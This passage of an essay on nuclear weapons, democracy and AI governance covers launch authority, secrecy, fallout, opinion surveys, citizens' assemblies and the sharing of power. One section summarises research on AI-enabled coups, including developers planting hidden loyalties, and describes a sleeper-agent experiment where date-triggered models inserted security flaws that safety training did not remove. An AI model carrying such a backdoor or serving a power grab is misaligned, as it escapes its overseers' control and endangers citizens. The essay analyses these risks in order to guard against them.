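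Foreign Policy In Focus dismisses such proposals as "tweaking" and argues that society should get rid of nuclear weapons instead of adjusting to them. Abolition may be the right goal, but citizens still need some control over the weapons in the meantime.

### How nuclear weapons concentrated power

In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his approval. Presidential control therefore began partly as a restraint on generals. An American president now has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and does not need the consent of Congress, the courts or the cabinet.

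Officers could refuse an order they thought was illegal, but the system discourages them from asking questions. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) calls any authorised nuclear strike essentially an authoritarian decision, even in a democracy, and concludes that the leader's wisdom and temperament matter most.

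Presidents have not always been well prepared to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Dahl cites an official who was responsible for the briefcase of nuclear launch options from Johnson's presidency to Carter's. The official said that its contents changed constantly but no president received an update, and that none could open the briefcase himself.

Secrecy also kept voters from judging what presidents did. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* lists nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. The public knew of only one, the Cuban missile crisis, when it happened, and typically learned about the others 30 or 40 years later. Most Americans didn't know the official policy either. Scarry's *War and the Social Contract* cites a 1984 poll in which 81% were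 unaware that the United States was prepared to use nuclear weapons first.

Governments harmed some people just by testing nuclear weapons. From 1951 to 1962 the United States set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind that they were safe. It warned makers of photographic film before tests because fallout could spoil their products, but it did not warn families whose children drank milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. According to an estimate published in 1997, the fallout caused between 11,000 and 212,000 additional thyroid cancers.

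The United States also carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The islanders had no vote in American elections. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, fallout landed on the inhabited island of Rongelap, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate everyone.

Dictatorship did not protect people any better. The Soviet Union set off more than 450 nuclear explosions at its main test site in Kazakhstan. Its doctors studied the effects on nearby villagers at a clinic disguised as a centre for a livestock disease. In the United States, people who had lived downwind could at least sue, campaign and lobby, and in 1990 Congress agreed to compensate many of them. This supports Dahl's view that democracies are better at correcting their mistakes, though the compensation came more than 25 years after open-air testing ended.

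### Whether nuclear weapons are compatible with democracy

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, thinks a country has to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because a very small number of people can use them to kill a very large number.

She argues that a people should consent to war in two ways. The American Constitution requires Congress to declare war, so hundreds of representatives have to debate the reasons in public. Soldiers then have to be willing to fight. Desertions from the French army rose from 509 in 1914 to 21,174 in 1917, the year of large mutinies. In 1919 British soldiers went on strike, partly because they didn't want to be sent to fight in Russia. A president can launch missiles without a vote in Congress or an army of willing soldiers.

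Scarry probably blames nuclear weapons for too much. American presidents had sent troops abroad without a declaration of war long before 1945, and conscripts have fought for years in wars they hated. *Bomb Control*, a critical review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of her 2014 book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, objects that she gives little credit to decades of American work on arms control. But she is right that soldiers can sometimes stop a conventional war after it has begun, and that a nuclear war would leave them no time to do so.

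Van Buuren's 2025 article *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* is more precise because it separates the effects of the weapons themselves from the effects of the strategies governments have chosen.

Sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is supposed to let a president retaliate in the few minutes before enemy missiles land. A first strike is much less urgent. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is enough time to consult legislators. Even retaliation could sometimes wait, because submarines would survive an attack. India plans for delayed retaliation. But waiting is riskier, since an attack might kill everyone with the authority to respond.

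Governments are secretive about nuclear weapons partly because they bluff. A government that threatens nuclear war but would never start one can't tell its voters that it is bluffing without also telling its enemies. Voters therefore can't tell whether a candidate is bluffing. If a government instead trusted the mere existence of its weapons to deter attackers, it could be much more open about its intentions and would have less excuse for hiding accidents and costs. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

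| Conflict with democracy | Can a nuclear state avoid it? | What it would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| One person can order a first strike | Yes | A slower decision and a greater chance of leaks |
| One person can order retaliation | Partly | Later and less certain retaliation |
| Leaders hide their intentions, costs and accidents | Largely | Less bluffing, and less certainty that enemies know little about its arsenal |
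| Citizens may be unable to stop a nuclear war or hold anyone responsible afterwards | No | Giving up the weapons |
| Foreigners live under the threat but have no vote | No | Giving up the weapons |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. Foreigners have no vote on American carbon emissions either, and few people conclude that climate policy is incompatible with democracy. Van Buuren accepts that nuclear weapons are not unique in limiting democracy. Her distinction is most useful for answering officials who cite the unavoidable conflicts to justify the avoidable ones.

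It is also useful for AI, where fewer decisions have to be made in minutes. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a government has time to consult other people before allowing one. An attack by AI agents might require a much faster response, but a government can give an official the power to disconnect a data centre without also letting that official approve new models.

### What the public would choose

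Giving the public more influence might not make nuclear war less likely. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how Americans would react to a choice like Truman's in 1945. They asked several hundred people to read an invented news report in which Iran had attacked an American ship and killed 2,403 people, the same number that died at Pearl Harbor. An American invasion had stalled, and continuing it would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to force a surrender.

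Different groups read different versions, with approximately these results:

| Option in the report | Share who preferred the bombing |
|---|---|
| A nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, or the invasion | 56% |
| A nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians, or the invasion | 48% |
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians, or the invasion | 67% |
| A nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, or a peace that leaves Iran's supreme leader as a figurehead | 40% |

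About 60% of respondents said they would approve if the president went ahead with the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians or 2 million. Those who approved of the deadlier strike accepted the deaths of 100 civilians for every American soldier saved.

Later studies found similar attitudes, but also showed that these attitudes can change. Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) asked Americans about a preventive attack on North Korea. Most opposed it, but about a third favoured a nuclear strike, and raising the expected North Korean deaths from 15,000 to 1.1 million made little difference. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) also found considerable support for nuclear strikes in Britain, France and Israel, though it varied by country. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the Iran experiment and found less support for bombing civilians when the survey raised the laws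 of war.

Respondents had a few minutes to consider an imaginary war, and they read in the report that the bombing would probably work, an assurance real leaders would not have. Even so, the results are strong evidence against assuming that ordinary people would refuse to use nuclear weapons.

Supporters of guardianship can point out that experts seem more cautious. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of American Cold War wargames and found that the officials and specialists who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. However, these wars were imaginary, and real presidents considered nuclear strikes more often than voters knew.

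The surveys are a good reason not to hold a referendum on a nuclear strike. They are a much weaker argument against requiring congressional consent, because Congress could then stop a president from launching but couldn't launch anything itself. The political scientist Bruce Russett was more optimistic about public opinion in general. According to Warnke's review of his book *Controlling the Sword*, Russett found that the public influences national security policy and thought that it should.

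### What citizens' assemblies have done

A citizens' assembly gives people time and evidence that a survey does not. The most relevant example is from South Korea, where President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors. In 2017 his government left the decision to a randomly selected group of citizens, who studied arguments from both sides for about a month and then met for three days. In an early poll, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. After the final meeting, 60% of the 471 participants voted to finish them. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed. A smaller majority of the participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future.

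Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion in 2016 and 2017. In its final votes, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. The two questions were different, but the assembly was a good guide to what the country would accept.

Other assemblies had less effect. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system. About 58% of voters supported it, but the government had set a threshold of 60%. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on an assembly's climate proposals "without filter", then weakened or rejected many of them. Dahl's rule that officials must explain their disagreements would have made this more embarrassing for Macron but wouldn't have prevented it.

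These cases show that ordinary people can handle a difficult technical subject if they get enough help. None depended on military secrets, and all allowed months for a decision. An assembly could therefore advise on how much risk an AI licence should permit, or on what evidence should end a ban, but not on how to respond to an attack in progress.

### What people want from AI policy

Surveys of Americans published in 2025 found more agreement between experts and the public about regulating AI than about its benefits. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most of the public had little confidence that the government could regulate AI well. In a Gallup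 survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 88% of people thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. These polls show broad support for public oversight, but little about how much money, convenience or medical progress people would give up for it, because the pollsters didn't ask respondents to make that trade-off.

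Deliberative exercises on AI have mostly dealt with narrower questions than whether anyone should build a superintelligence. In 2024 Belgium's government asked 60 randomly selected people to advise on European AI policy over three weekends. The next year Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a discussion for several technology companies, in which about 500 people in the United States and India considered how AI agents should behave. Participants were generally comfortable with agents doing routine tasks but wanted more safeguards for medical and financial ones. These findings may help companies design products.

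### Seizing power without human help

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders ignored orders to drag legislators out, and many soldiers held back. The 190 legislators who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in within hours. Troops that obeyed every order could have prevented the vote.

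Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, who can all refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did these jobs, one person or a small group might take over without the people who do them now. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

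They describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could secretly give a system a hidden loyalty that might go unnoticed until the system was running an army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers and plan a takeover.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns about loyal automated armies and adds that a cyberattack could give the attacker control of an enemy's weapons instead of disabling them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) considers the extreme case of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence can overpower any existing political or military authority. Elections and courts could then no longer remove that person from power.

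There is some evidence that hidden loyalties are possible. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. But a model that inserts bugs when it sees a certain date is much simpler than one that waits for years and then helps to overthrow a government. Robots are far from replacing most soldiers, though a coup might need control of only a few essential units and communication systems.

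*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power isn't enough to show that a catastrophe would follow, so anyone who predicts one should explain why courts, rivals and other means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues plausibly argue that these would fail because they all ultimately depend on people who could be replaced. Their argument is weaker for the near future, when anyone trying to seize power would still need many people to install, repair and supply the machines.

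### How to make a coup harder

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt strict rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several groups so that no one has sole access. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

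A military AI could refuse orders to shut down a legislature, just as a soldier should. Somebody would still have to decide which orders are illegal, and the people who trained the system would strongly influence that decision. Publishing the rules would let others check them, and independent auditors could test whether the system followed them.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if a coup would require systems from more than one of them. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each independently has a 10% chance of having sold the government a disloyal system. If any one system could seize power alone, the risk would be 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. If a coup required at least two of the three, the risk would fall to about 3%. Governments should therefore divide critical powers between the systems instead of giving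 each supplier a complete army. They also need suppliers that don't all build on the same underlying model.

A supplier can also act as a check, as Anthropic did when it refused to allow some military uses of its AI. That protected the public from some kinds of misuse, but it left the decision to a company that voters could not remove.

### Deudney's case for dividing power

The political theorist Daniel Deudney makes a general argument for this kind of division in *Bounding Power* (2007), drawing on a republican tradition concerned with preventing domination. He argues that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence between groups, and from hierarchy, in which a ruler can turn violence against them. A powerful central government may prevent anarchy by creating this kind of hierarchy.

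He argues that technology changes how large a common system of restraint has to be. When armies moved on foot, distant countries could mostly ignore each other. Missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour, so he thinks nuclear weapons have made worldwide anarchy too dangerous. He wants states to restrain one another through arms control rather than form a single world state with its own nuclear arsenal.

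His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight each other, but they kept their militias, and the federal government had only a small army in peacetime. Congress, the president and the states each held some of the power to use force. This arrangement kept peace among the states for over seventy years and then broke down over slavery, so dividing power can't settle every conflict. The states also shared a language and had recently fought on the same side, which made the arrangement easier.

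Deudney's argument connects the debate about nuclear democracy to foreign threats. As van Buuren explains it, the greater these threats are, the more pressure a democracy faces to give up some of its safeguards to survive. An arms agreement that gives leaders more time to decide could therefore strengthen democracy at home. Even if international control reduced citizens' control, as its opponents often assume it would, an arms race could reduce it more.

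For AI, the same approach would mean that no single person or group could train, deploy and command a powerful system. A regulator might approve the training, an independent board might hold part of the key to the model, and the legislature might decide whether the army could use it. Each of these bodies should be able to stop the work, but restarting it should require several of them to agree. This would sometimes block a useful project, but a delay is usually easier to undo than a seizure of power by whoever controls the system.

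### How the five frameworks fare

An international authority could represent more of the people who share the risk than any national government does. However, voters would be several steps removed from its decisions, because they would elect a legislature, which would supervise a government, which would appoint one of many delegates. In Forethought's version, American voters would have indirect control over most decisions and people in most other countries would have almost none. If such a project became a world government, citizens might have given up their authority permanently. The authority would be more accountable if it published its votes, gave several members the right to halt the work and had a randomly chosen assembly from all the affected countries, though the United States would probably resist the assembly.

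Under a worldwide ban, nobody would have a superintelligence to use to seize power. The public statement calling for a prohibition also comes closest to Dahl's ideal, since it would require strong public support before development could resume. But the draft treaty leaves that decision to the American and Chinese governments, and only the American government faces competitive elections. Inspections and intelligence gathering could also create a new area of government secrecy. A large assembly, like Dahl's minipopulus, could review the ban every few years and require both governments to explain why they were keeping or lifting it.

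A national project does worst on this question because it would be the most like nuclear command in its secrecy and concentration of power. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would not change this, since it would judge only technical safety. At a minimum, the law should bar the project from supplying every one of the government's critical systems and give legislators from opposing parties access to its records.

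The easiest option is to keep authority delegated under licensing and audit. A legislature can change the law, a court can review a decision, and competing companies can expose each other's mistakes. This arrangement works only if the regulator publishes enough for people to judge it, which the secrecy of the American tests in 2026 prevented. Foreigners would have little say, and a founder with most of a company's votes could still make important decisions for everyone. An assembly could set the level of acceptable risk and leave the technical judgement to the regulator.

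Dispersed development makes it hardest for one ruler to control everything, because rivals would have their own AI and more people would be able to refuse to cooperate. But it also lets every developer decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. In that respect, each laboratory would be a small group of guardians nobody had chosen. People living near a careless biology laboratory would have no more influence over its experiments than people downwind of the Nevada test site had over the nuclear tests there, unless a government gave them the right to stop the work.
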